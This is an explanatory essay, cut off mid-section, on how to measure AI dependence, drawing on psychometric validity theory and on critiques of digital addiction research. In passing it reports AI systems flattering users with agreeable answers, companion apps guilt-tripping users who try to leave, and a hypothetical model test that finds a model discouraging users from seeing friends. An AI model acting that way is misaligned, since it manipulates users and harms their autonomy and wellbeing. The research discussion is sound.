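# Measuring Dependence on AI: Lessons from the Problems of Digital Addiction Research

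## What a measurement of AI dependence claims

AI dependence is a need for an AI system that impairs a person's control over their use, their functioning in daily life or their ability to do things unaided. The term covers both someone who keeps trying and failing to spend fewer nights talking to a companion chatbot and someone who can no longer write a business letter without an AI assistant. Researchers, regulators and AI companies want to know how common it is and whether particular products encourage it. Since the mid-1990s, psychologists have tried to measure similar dependence on the internet, video games, smartphones and social media. Their attempts drew much criticism, much of which also applies to measuring AI dependence.

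A company might release a new chatbot model and state in its deployment report that "2% of users are dependent". This could be a claim about the users, the model, or the product's effect on a population, and evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

### People, models and populations

If the sentence is a claim about users, it means that two in every hundred have a condition. To support that claim, the company needs an instrument that distinguishes dependent people from those who are merely enthusiastic. It also has to state the population and period, because prevalence is the share of a particular population that has a condition in a particular period. The rate among people who answered a pop-up survey may differ from the rate among all users, because people who worry about their use may be more or less willing to answer.

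The company may instead have tested the model without asking any users. It may have run several thousand prepared conversations, found that in 2% of them the model discouraged the user from seeing friends or presented itself as irreplaceable, and somebody may then have reported this as a finding about users. Supporting a claim about the model requires realistic test conversations and raters who agree on what counts as encouraging dependence. Such a test can expose a bad model before release, but it cannot show that anybody is dependent, because no users took part.

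A claim about the product's effect is harder to support than either. The claim is that some dependent people would not be dependent without the chatbot, so it requires a comparison with similar people who did not have it, preferably because they were randomly assigned to go without. A prevalence figure cannot replace that comparison. Suppose the company counts 20,000 dependent people among a million users. If 15,000 of them were already dependent on an older chatbot and switched, the new product can account for at most 5,000 new cases, or 0.5% of users.

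Measurement theory allows all three. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick listed group solidarity, the quality of artistic products and school dropout rates among the things that scores can describe, and applied the same standards to those scores as to scores that describe a person. The mistake is to collect evidence about one object and report a result about another.

### Construct, reliability and validity

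Researchers cannot observe a user's dependence on AI directly, as they can height. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Because the attribute is postulated, researchers need evidence that it exists.

The reliability of a measurement is how consistent its scores are across questions, occasions or raters. Its validity is how far evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of those scores. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but wrong, and weighing oneself again will not reveal the error. Detecting it requires a known weight or a better scale, and researchers have no equivalent of a known weight for dependence.

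Questionnaire studies often report internal consistency, a kind of reliability usually measured by Cronbach's alpha. It is high when people who agree with one item tend to agree with the rest. High internal consistency does not establish validity, though the two are easily confused. Five rewordings of "I use a chatbot every day" would produce very consistent answers without measuring harm. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency may even lower validity. A habit of answering the same way whatever the question makes answers consistent, and they described a reasoning test whose scores depended strongly on a habit of choosing "probably true" over "certainly true".

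Messick named two faults that a measure can have, sometimes both at once. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure is too narrow. For example, a dependence questionnaire that covers only feelings for a companion chatbot misses people who can no longer work unaided. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than what the measure is meant to capture affects the score. A programmer whose employer requires an AI tool all day will agree that they use it for hours and would struggle without it, and may score as dependent because of their job.

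### What makes a score valid

An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle can check whether the scores predict good work, without needing to know what the puzzle measures. Cronbach and Meehl wrote for researchers who have no such criterion to check scores against. They argued that even a psychiatrist's rating is not an adequate criterion, since the psychiatrist also sees only a sample of the person's behaviour and may judge it badly. They proposed that the researcher set out a theory of the construct, in the form of lawlike statements that connect it to other constructs and to things one can observe. They called this set of statements a nomological network. The researcher derives predictions from the network and checks them.

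Their worked example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the test is only meant to predict sweating. But anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to consider rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, which fits anxiety, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which counts against ambition. The equivalent for AI dependence would be a score that rises with failed attempts to cut down and with real trouble during an outage, and that has little to do with whether a person's job requires the tool.

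Validity is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes put limits on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance, the spread in people's scores, that two measures have in common. Cronbach and Meehl took a supposed test of creativity, with creativity defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of its reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower limit is 0.60² = 36%. Creativity then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variance. Similarly, if a dependence questionnaire correlated 0.40 with compulsory hours at work, and the definition of dependence excluded those hours, at least 16% of the questionnaire's reliable variance would have nothing to do with dependence.

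That proviso matters because researchers can use the same word for different things. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of one researcher who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test works will convince the first that it has failed. A company that counts only users who cannot log off and a regulator that also counts students who cannot write unaided are in the same position. This is why Cronbach and Meehl held that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". They asked test developers to state the proposed interpretation, how well supported they think it is, and on what evidence, none of which the sentence about 2% of users provides.

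Messick extended the argument from the meaning of scores to their consequences. If a company uses a dependence score to lock people out of their accounts, an appraisal of that use should include what happens to those people. Messick separated harm that comes from a faulty score, which is a problem of measurement, from harm that follows an accurate one, which is a problem of policy. The joint *Standards* of three American professional bodies in education and psychology similarly define validity as how far evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, calls this a consensus definition that makes interpretation and use one idea. But Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that supporting what a score means and defending what people do with it are incompatible concerns under one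 name.

For practical purposes the most useful version is that of Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, who treats validation as an argument. One writes down every claim that the intended reading and use of a score involve, and then evaluates the claims. Behind "2% of users are dependent", read as a statement about people, stand at least these:

- Respondents' answers reflect what they do and feel.
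- The same people would score about the same next week.
- The respondents resemble the company's users as a whole.
- People above the cut-off suffer impairment, and people below it mostly do not.
- Whatever the company does about the number helps the users it reaches.

If a company has no evidence that high scorers suffer impairment, it does not have a count of dependent people, even if it has excellent evidence that scores are stable from week to week.

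Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject this view. On their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other attributes do not settle whether a test is valid. They argue that research should study the process by which the attribute produces the answers. *The end of construct validity*, a 2009 paper by Borsboom and other colleagues, supports their account with the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials gave off. If validity belongs to interpretations and depends on the evidence available at the time, then readings of phlogiston "were valid" until chemists refuted the theory. The paper calls such implications absurd because phlogiston never existed.

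The objection is serious for AI dependence, because nobody has established that failed attempts to log off, distress during an outage and fading skills come from a single condition. If they do not, no questionnaire can be valid for "dependence" in Borsboom's sense, however well its items correlate. Still, a construct can start out vague and later prove sound. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of temperature, which began with the observation that some objects feel hotter than others. Mercury thermometers were accepted because observers agreed on their readings and measured melting points were nearly constant, and the kinetic theory of heat later explained why. AI dependence may also prove to be real, or it may prove not to exist, like phlogiston. Meanwhile, a company can make a narrower claim, such as that 2% of surveyed users reported both failing to cut down and having trouble at work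 because of their use in the past month. That claim also needs good evidence, but it does not require a single underlying condition.

### From a joke to a diagnosis

*Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (2025) traces the idea of addiction without a drug to the psychiatrist Isaac Marks, who introduced the term "non-chemical addictions" in 1990. According to *How Have Researchers Acknowledged and Controlled for Academic Work Activity*, another psychiatrist, Ivan Goldberg, coined "Internet Addiction Disorder" as satire five years later, with symptoms that included "voluntary or involuntary typing movements of the fingers". *The effect of physical activities on internet addiction in college students* (2025) treats the term as a serious proposal and credits Goldberg with "seminal work".

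Serious research began at about the same time. *Internet addiction among young Bangladeshi adults* (Griffiths and Mamun, 2020) dates Griffiths's first paper on "technological addictions" to February 1995 and his first on internet addiction to November 1996, a month before the better-known paper by the psychologist Kimberly Young. Young's questionnaire became a common diagnostic tool. According to *Impairments of Sociocognitive Functions in Individuals with Behavioral Addictions*, it adapts the criteria for pathological gambling in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the handbook of the American Psychiatric Association. *Internet Addiction* reported that by 2012 China and South Korea had both identified internet addiction as a significant public health threat.

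Scales then spread from one technology to the next. In *Does Smartphone Addiction Fall on a Continuum of Addictive Behaviors?*, Yu and Sussman (2020) found 22 articles on smartphone addiction or problematic smartphone use from 2007 in Google Scholar, and 1,020 from 2017. Of the 108 studies they reviewed, 63% had no explicit theory, and only 20 considered whether the supposed addiction was to the phone or to what people did on it. "AI dependence" is similarly ambiguous, since it might mean dependence on a particular model, a role-played companion or any tool that writes code.

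Researchers could easily produce a figure for AI dependence by replacing "gaming" with "ChatGPT" in an existing questionnaire. *A psychometric approach to assessments of problematic use of online pornography* (Mennig, Tennie and Barke, 2020) made the same kind of substitution for social networks and pornography, using a nine-question gaming questionnaire and keeping its cut-off of five "yes" answers. Internal consistency was high, at 0.89 and 0.88, and 3.4% of the social network sample (24 out of 700 people) and 7.1% of the pornography sample scored as problematic users. The participants had followed links in online forums, social networks and mailing lists, so neither figure is a prevalence for users in general. A cut-off set for gaming also isn't automatically valid for other activities.

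Official recognition has been much slower, and so far it extends only to gambling and gaming.

| Behaviour | DSM-5 (2013) | ICD-11 (adopted 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Gambling disorder | Gambling disorder |
| Video gaming | Internet gaming disorder, a condition for further study | Gaming disorder |
| Internet use in general | No diagnosis | No separate diagnosis |
| Smartphone or social media use | No diagnosis | No separate diagnosis |
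| Use of AI systems | No diagnosis | No separate diagnosis |

The DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder in Section III, which holds proposals that need more research. According to *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* (2025), a tentative diagnosis requires meeting five of nine criteria within twelve months, and the criteria come from substance use and gambling. The World Health Organization went further when its member states recognised gaming disorder on 25 May 2019 as part of the eleventh *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD-11), with implementation due from 1 January 2022. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025) write in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* that the diagnosis requires impaired control over gaming, priority for gaming over other activities, and continued play despite negative consequences, normally for twelve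 months and with significant distress or impairment. Frequent play alone is not enough. ICD-11 leaves out deception and escapism, which DSM-5 counts and which are also common among enthusiastic players without a disorder, so the two manuals can give different rates of disorder for the same group of gamers.

The recognition of gaming disorder did not end the dispute over it. Musetti and colleagues describe a study by Hong and colleagues in which the rate of gaming disorder stayed about the same over a year while 60.4% of the diagnosed participants changed diagnosis. The many mild cases in the sample may explain some of the turnover, but a steady rate of 2% could likewise consist largely of different people each year. The review also covers a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore, in which Ferguson and colleagues concluded that problematic gaming made more sense as a consequence of other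 disorders, notably mood disorders and ADHD, than as a condition of its own. Brain studies that find similarities with gambling and substance-use disorders support the case for an addiction, but their methods vary so much that the results are hard to pool.

The evidence for AI is even thinner. Both manuals in the table predate ChatGPT. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. The reviewers found that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not show either true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. Twelve studies, two of them preprints, cannot rule out such a disorder, but a company that writes "dependent" in a deployment report has no accepted diagnosis to cite and must define the word itself.

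Three criticisms of the older research matter for measuring AI dependence. First, the symptoms in the questionnaires mostly come from substance use and gambling, often through the components model of addiction (a list of six features that addictions supposedly share), so the questionnaires presuppose the addiction they are meant to detect. Second, much of the research relies on people's own accounts of how much they use a technology, and Yu and Sussman name self-report bias among the field's main limitations. Third, analysis is flexible enough that a researcher choosing among many items, cut-offs, outcomes and statistical models may, without any dishonesty, settle on the combination that gives a striking result. In another study that Musetti and colleagues review, Adamkovic and colleagues analysed gaming symptoms in many alternative ways and found that changing how they operationalised a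 single item significantly altered the pattern of connections among the symptoms.

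## Separating dependence from attachment and heavy use

Many questionnaires for technology addictions take their symptoms from the components model, which the British psychologist Mark Griffiths set out in 2005. Griffiths (2019), in *The evolution of the 'components model of addiction'*, describes how the model grew out of lists of common features that another psychologist, Iain Brown, had drawn up. Griffiths changed some of Brown's entries and settled on six:

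- Salience: the activity becomes the most important one in a person's life and dominates their thoughts, feelings and behaviour.
- Mood modification: the person does it to get a buzz, or to escape or numb bad feelings.
- Tolerance: the person needs more and more of it to get the same effect.
- Withdrawal: the person feels bad when they stop or cannot do it.
- Conflict: it clashes with other people, with work and other activities, or with what the person wants for themselves.
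- Relapse: the person stops or cuts down, then returns to the old pattern.

Brown's 1993 list also included loss of control, which is not a separate component in Griffiths's model. Griffiths holds that a behaviour counts as an addiction only if all six components are present. As a rule of thumb, he distinguishes healthy enthusiasms from addictions by whether they add to a person's life or take away from it.

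Researchers adapt the model to a new technology by writing a question or two for each component and choosing a cut-off. Griffiths lists scales built on his model for exercise, work, Facebook, YouTube, Tinder, shopping, dancing, tanning and watching television series.

### The overpathologising critique

In 2015, the psychologist Joël Billieux and colleagues objected that researchers can find an addiction in almost any daily activity if they assume at the start that it is addictive, write questions that fit the assumption, and then look for traits that often go with addiction, such as impulsivity. No step in this procedure could show them that the assumption was wrong. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* calls this the "confirmatory approach". Its analysis of two social media questionnaires is evidence against treating salience and tolerance, two of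 the six components, as signs of problematic use.

Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues (2017), in *How can we conceptualize behavioral addiction without pathologizing common behaviors*, proposed a definition that starts from harm. On their definition, a behavioural addiction is a repeated behaviour that causes serious distress or functional impairment (trouble with work, study, health or relationships) and persists over time. They added four exclusions. A behaviour is not an addiction if:

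1. an underlying disorder, such as depression, explains it better;
2. the person willingly chooses an activity that may harm them, as top athletes do;
3. it takes up a great deal of time and attention for a while but causes no significant impairment or distress;
4. it is a way of coping.

Griffiths (2017), in *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities*, replied that the first, second and fourth exclusions would also rule out most people who are addicted to alcohol or drugs. Many of these people have another disorder such as depression, they chose to start drinking or taking drugs, and many do it to cope. He did not object to the third exclusion, so both sides accept that spending long hours on an activity without harm is not an addiction.

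The critics made a concession in *Behavioural Addiction Open Definition 2.0* (Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues, 2017), narrowing the fourth exclusion to temporary coping that is an expected response to common stresses or losses. Under this wording, a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening for two months after the funeral is not addicted. If he is still doing so three years later and has lost his job over it, the exclusion no longer applies. They kept the second exclusion to protect hobbies and passions, arguing that a behaviour is no longer a willing choice once the person has lost control of it. They wanted children to be assessed individually to determine whether they cannot control the behaviour or are making a choice that makes sense to them.

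The two sides still disagree about tolerance and withdrawal. Griffiths says researchers have demonstrated both in gambling and, to varying degrees, in video gaming. Billieux and his co-authors answer that this is true only if one calls wanting to do more of something "tolerance" and being reluctant to give it up "withdrawal". Their doubt seems even more reasonable for AI, because someone who sends a chatbot twice as many messages as last year may simply have found more uses for it.

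Griffiths conceded that published rates of behavioural addiction are probably too high, because scales built on his model usually don't require all six of its components. With a cut-off of four, a person can score as addicted without any conflict or withdrawal. He also complained that many questions leave out the harm in his definitions. His definition of salience includes cravings and deteriorating social behaviour, but a question may cover only how often someone thinks about the activity.

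*Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* uses the definition from Griffiths's critics to argue that some daydreaming is a disorder, because studies found that it damaged people's daily functioning and social relations. The definition can therefore support a new condition, although Griffiths suspected that his critics' approach could rule out almost any behaviour as an addiction.

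Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, extended the objection to chatbots. They counted at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on criteria for substance use disorders. In their view, the label requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, which was missing from research on chatbots. They feared unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools. One survey in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* put 76% of 1,000 chatbot users at light to moderate dependence. This suggests that a questionnaire can define dependence too broadly, since it is hard to believe that three quarters of those users had trouble functioning.

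### The case for taking addiction seriously

Other researchers think chatbots have features that make dependence likely. Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) name three in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?* ChatGPT answers every question seriously and politely, so people ask it things they would hesitate to ask anyone else. It can refer back to earlier conversations, which makes users feel known. It is also good at many tasks, so working with it feels rewarding and people lose track of time. The relationship takes very little effort compared with a human one, and it rarely disappoints. For example, a user who keeps asking why remote work is bad for productivity may keep getting answers that agree, and return for more.

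This plausibly explains why people come back, but a patient teacher who remembers a pupil's earlier questions has much the same features. Yankouskaya and her co-authors present no new data. They acknowledge that fears of addictive AI lack sufficient evidence, and they use "addiction" to mean a tendency towards dependent behaviour, without applying diagnostic criteria.

Teenagers' own accounts are harder to dismiss. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky et al., 2025), a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, analysed 318 posts by users who indicated they were 13 to 17. The posts came from the Reddit forum for Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. One writer had skipped classes to keep chatting, another reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, and a third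 had deleted the app but still felt guilty about abandoning the characters. In 60 posts (18.9%), the writers were frustrated with their use, often because they wanted to stop and could not. In 40 they put Character.AI before everything else, and in 15 they described quitting and coming back. If the accounts are accurate, some teenagers do have the impaired control, distress and trouble in daily life that Ciudad-Fernández and her co-authors asked for evidence of.

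The posts cannot show how many teenagers are affected, because the researchers searched the forum for words such as "addict", "obsess", "craving" and "quit" and were bound to find people who were struggling. They drew the reasons for starting and stopping from the posts themselves, but they sorted the symptoms into Griffiths's six components, so they could not have found out whether another set would have fitted better.

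They also sorted the posts generously, counting 43 posts about strong bonds with a character as salience and 22 posts by users upset about changes to the site as withdrawal. Only five posts reported growing use, which is closer to what tolerance means. Since they found mood modification in just 13 posts, at most 13 of the 318 (4%) could contain all six components that Griffiths requires. The other 305 writers may have had symptoms that they did not mention.

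A larger study from the same group, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), drew 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts relevant to teenagers. Users described comfort and a chance to explore their identity or rehearse relationships, as well as emotional dependence and disrupted schoolwork. They felt guilt or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* notes that accounts like these clarify what people experience but do not estimate prevalence or show that AI caused the harm.

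There is also a practical argument for acting before anyone has clinical proof. Gaming disorder was recognized 24 years after Griffiths's first paper on technological addictions, and a 13-year-old who waited that long for a diagnosis of AI dependence would be 37. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025 without waiting for such proof.

This is a good argument for acting early on evidence of harm, but not for calling the harm an addiction. For example, Neuroscience News describes a study that criticises companies for "guilt-tripping" users who try to delete their accounts. A regulator could ban such messages on evidence that they stop people from leaving when they want to, without diagnosing anyone. Early action can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Some of the teenagers on Reddit were grieving because the company had removed characters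 they loved.

### What attachment requires

That grief could be a symptom of addiction, or it could be what anyone feels on losing a companion. The review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues found bonds but no proof of true attachment, which in psychology is a narrower idea than fondness. *AI in Psychotherapy* gives the definition of the psychiatrist John Bowlby, who in 1969 described a bond with four features:

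- Proximity seeking: the person wants to be near the attachment figure.
- Separation distress: they suffer when the figure is gone.
- Safe haven: they turn to the figure for comfort and feel safe with them.
- Secure base: they draw enough security from the bond to go out and explore the world.

A user who opens an app whenever they are upset and panics during an outage shows the first three features of attachment. The fourth, using the chatbot as a secure base, is harder to establish because the evidence is what the user goes on to do outside the conversations. It is also evidence against dependence, because a person who uses a chatbot this way does more in the rest of their life. For example, talking to a chatbot might give a shy person the confidence to join a choir.

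Not all researchers apply the full standard. An article from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard presents work by De Freitas that applies all four markers to AI companions. According to *Human-AI attachment*, some researchers insist on the classic definition, while others look for people who seek out an AI when upset, suffer when separated from it and consistently find safety or comfort in it. The looser definition would group users who are giving up other parts of their lives for a chatbot with users who are not.

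Separation distress causes the most confusion because it is a normal part of attachment but also looks like withdrawal. When the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, users reacted with grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal. But people who lose a partner react in the same way without being considered addicted, so these reactions alone can't distinguish dependence from attachment.

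Asking whether a person would accept an equally capable replacement can help separate dependence from attachment. A person who depends on what an AI system can do should adapt to a good substitute, whereas a person attached to one companion may not want another. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* builds on this difference, proposing that the concern should be a repeated inability to adapt when a particular AI relationship changes, if this leads to lasting distress or interferes with daily life. The proposal is still a hypothesis, but it allows for a strong bond that does no harm.

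People can also lose control of their use without forming an emotional bond with a chatbot. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* covers a study of 334 posts and comments from 14 discussion boards. The three patterns were emotional attachment, escape into roleplay, and endless rounds of questions and answers. An attachment questionnaire would probably miss people with the third pattern.

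### What existing AI questionnaires ask about

Research on AI has often mixed up dependence, attachment and heavy use. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, more than half of them with university students. They sorted the studies into three groups: compulsive use (including behavioural addiction), cognitive overreliance, and emotional dependence. Then they read the questionnaires and sorted the studies again by the content of the questions.

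The questions often didn't match the kind of dependence a study was framed around. Of 15 studies framed around compulsive use or addiction, seven used questions mainly about it. Of seven framed around cognitive overreliance, two used questions mainly about overreliance. Of six framed around emotional dependence, only one used questions mainly about emotional dependence, and four used questions about compulsive use instead. (A few studies belong to more than one group.) One study of companion chatbots borrowed seven questions from a scale for fast food addiction.

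Another questionnaire added up agreement with "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". The first statement is about control, the second about a bond and the third about a preference that may be sensible, so two people can get the same total for different reasons.

Dagnino and her co-authors warn against treating all reliance as a disorder. Much of it may be what they call adaptive delegation, like using a calculator. They consider reliance, habit and even attachment a problem only when they come with functional impairment, loss of control or distress. They also suspect that the three groups overlap in practice, since someone who starts using a chatbot for homework may later turn to it for comfort. To test this, researchers have to measure the three separately.

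### Four users

A programmer might use an AI coding tool for nine hours a day because their employer requires it, and not think about it after work. This is heavy use, but they would probably agree that the tool dominates their day, that they use it more than last year and that outages make them irritable. A poorly designed questionnaire would record these answers as salience, tolerance and withdrawal. If the programmer approves faulty code because the tool wrote it, that is overreliance, and someone would have to check the code to detect it. It would be dependence if the programmer could no longer program without the tool and this caused them problems.

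The second user talks to the same companion character for an hour every evening. They look forward to it, feel better afterwards and were miserable for several days when an update changed the character's personality. They also sleep well, do their job and see their friends. Their emotional bond is attachment in Bowlby's sense if it also helps them do things elsewhere in their life. They may score as addicted on a questionnaire, because they would report salience, mood modification and something like withdrawal. But without conflict or impairment, their use meets neither Griffiths's definition of addiction nor that of his critics. That would change if they began turning down invitations so that they could talk to the character, and could not stop doing so even though they missed their friends.

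A student who cannot start an essay without a chatbot may use it for only 20 minutes a day and feel no attachment to it. Measures of time and attachment would both miss the problem. If the student wants to learn to write, this help works against that goal, so accepting it is overreliance. Establishing dependence requires seeing what the student can do without the chatbot. In one experiment that Dagnino and her co-authors review, students who had worked with AI did worse at problem-solving and coding once they lost access to it. But this student may have had trouble starting essays long before using AI. If so, anxiety might explain the difficulty better, and taking away the chatbot would not cure it.

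The last person has deleted a companion app five times since the spring and reinstalled it each time, usually after midnight. They are often late for work, and their manager has warned them. This is problematic use because they have poor control over it and it is harming them. It is also AI dependence in the broad sense, whether or not the person loves the character. A clinician would still have to consider whether depression explains the behaviour better or whether it is a temporary response to something like a divorce, and then see whether it lasts. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* cites a five-year study of several supposed behavioural addictions in which excessive involvement was often transient.

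Ranked by hours, the programmer comes first and the student close to last, although the student has the more serious problem.

### Separate definitions

More than one of the following terms may fit the same person, so a study should score each separately. A company with evidence for only one row of the table should use only that row's term.

| Term | Definition | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
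| Heavy use | Much more use than a stated comparison group | Logged use, with compulsory use at work counted separately |
| Attachment | An emotional bond with an AI system, which may or may not do harm | Reports of a bond; for the strict sense, signs of all four of Bowlby's features, including a secure base |
| Emotional dependence | A need for an AI system's comfort or company that impairs control or functioning | Evidence of the need, and of lasting interference with daily life or failed attempts to do without |
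| Overreliance | Accepting AI output or help when it is wrong or when doing so harms the user's own aims | Decisions on tasks where the AI is sometimes wrong; for harm to learning, work done without AI |
| Problematic use | Use marked by poor control and harm, as scored by a questionnaire, without a diagnosis | Answers about both control and harm, repeated over time, from a questionnaire checked against interviews |
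| AI dependence | A need for an AI system that impairs control, functioning or ability | Evidence of the need and of at least one named impairment, with a check on other explanations |
| AI addiction | A clinical disorder that nobody has yet established | Agreed diagnostic criteria, clinical assessment, and proof of persistent impairment that other disorders do not explain better |

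## Testing a dependence questionnaire

A definition of problematic use helps little if the questionnaire built on it picks out the wrong people. Developers run a series of tests to prevent this, but Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020), in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, showed that a questionnaire for an absurd disorder can pass most of them. They took 37 items from four published scales for Facebook and social media use and reworded them to be about spending time with friends. One reworded item was "I become irritable if I am unable to spend time with friends". They gave the items to 807 people, recruited mainly through 11 British universities, and again to 313 of them four weeks later. Scores were stable, and they correlated with personality, risk-taking and hours spent with friends in plausible directions. A common scoring rule classified 558 of the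 807 (69%) as addicted to their friends.

The paper was satire, and Satchell and colleagues asked readers to be as sceptical of social media addiction scales as of their own. If a scale for a made-up disorder can pass the usual tests, passing them is weak evidence that a disorder exists. The paper does not prove that social media addiction is unreal. If someone reworded an alcohol questionnaire to be about water, most people would score as addicts, but nobody would conclude from this that alcoholism is a myth.

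### Writing the items

Developers should start by listing what the construct includes and excludes. They then write several items for each part and ask experts, and preferably also people with the problem, whether anything is missing. A questionnaire fails this step if it misses part of the construct or also measures something else, the two faults Messick described.

Harris, Regan and colleagues (2020), in *Problematic Mobile Phone and Smartphone Use Scales*, reviewed 78 scales for phone use, 70 of which were meant to measure problematic use. Most covered ideas from addiction research such as craving, tolerance and withdrawal, and seven were developed using the criteria for gambling disorder. Yet Harris and colleagues note that very little research had documented loss of control, tolerance or withdrawal in phone users.

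Some AI scales also borrow their content. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker et al., 2025) describes the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, whose 11 items adapt the DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder. It also describes the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, which has eight items about seeking information, carrying out tasks and how intensively people use chatbots. Being required to use chatbots at work could raise scores on this second scale.

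Yankouskaya and colleagues based their own questionnaire, the LLM-D12, on a theory of why people come to depend on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Six items cover "instrumental dependency", or relying on an LLM for decisions and thinking. Six more cover "relationship dependency", or treating it as a companion or a sentient being. Scoring the two separately avoids combining reliance and affection in one total. However, they say that dependency in their sense need not involve dysfunction, so a company that used the LLM-D12 would need a separate measure of impairment before it could report AI dependence.

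Researchers can also ask users what belongs in a questionnaire. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 what dependence on AI meant to them. They described turning to a chatbot constantly, saving effort, and handing over learning, decisions or emotional problems. Many described abilities fading. One participant could not start a project without brainstorming with AI, and a programmer had noticed their coding skills weakening as they wrote less code and reviewed more. Items adapted from gaming disorder would probably miss both problems, since people don't usually worry that gamers will lose a skill because a game does the task for them.

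### Understanding the items

Respondents may understand an item differently from its author. Developers can check for this by asking a few people to explain each item in their own words and give the example they had in mind when they answered. If the examples are about something other than what the item is meant to measure, the item needs rewriting.

In *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (Tiring and İslamoğlu, 2026), five translators put the items into Turkish, another five who had not seen the original translated them back, and three experts compared the versions. The researchers then interviewed 20 people, who found the items understandable and suggested small changes. This is more than many developers do, although people can find an item clear and still misread it.

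Milton and colleagues seem to have found such a case. People who considered themselves dependent were more likely than others to report using chatbots for "the pleasure it gives me to know more about the chatbot". Although this wording suggests interest in a companion, only five of them used chatbots for companionship. Milton and colleagues suspect that the others were thinking of enjoyable conversations.

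The word "addiction" also causes problems. Nature Asia's *Psychology* (2025), a press release, describes a study in which Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users. Of these, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted to Instagram, but only 2% had symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood suspected that the news media had contributed to this gap. In three years of American news coverage, they found 4,383 articles with the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 with "social media habit".

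They then ran an experiment with 824 other users. Those they prompted to think of their Instagram use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more. Poor control is one of the symptoms that dependence questionnaires are supposed to detect, so a survey headed "ChatGPT Addiction Scale" might cause some of the loss of control it measures. A company could check by giving a random half of its respondents the same items under the heading "How you use ChatGPT". If the two halves score differently, the heading is affecting the answers.

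### Consistent answers

Cronbach's alpha is usually the first statistic that developers report. When items vary about equally, it depends on only two quantities, the number of items *k* and their average correlation with each other *r*:

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Six items that correlate 0.5 on average give an alpha of 3 / 3.5 = 0.86. Twelve such items give 6 / 6.5 = 0.92, so a developer can raise alpha by adding similar items, whatever the items measure.

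A questionnaire can have a high alpha even when its items measure more than one thing. Suppose six items measure loss of control and six measure fondness for a chatbot character. Items correlate at 0.7 within each set and at zero across sets. The average correlation over all 66 pairs of items is then 0.32, which gives an alpha of 0.85. Most developers would be pleased with that figure, although the total score mixes two unrelated attributes.

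The phone scales in Harris and colleagues' review had alphas from 0.53 to 0.97. Values from about 0.70 to 0.95 commonly count as acceptable. There is an upper limit because near-perfect agreement between items suggests that they are rewordings of each other.

Alpha also comes from a single sitting, so a retest is needed to show whether the same people would score similarly next month. Harris and colleagues found no retest figure in the development papers of 68 of the 78 scales, including some of the most widely used. The friend-addiction questionnaire did better on this point than most serious phone scales, with correlations between its two sittings of 0.72, 0.80 and 0.86 for its three groups of items.

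Retesting is harder for AI dependence. If a company replaces its model between the two sittings, scores may change because users' dependence really changed. Questionnaire developers should record which model people were using each time, and retest soon enough that most people are still using the same one.

### One attribute or several

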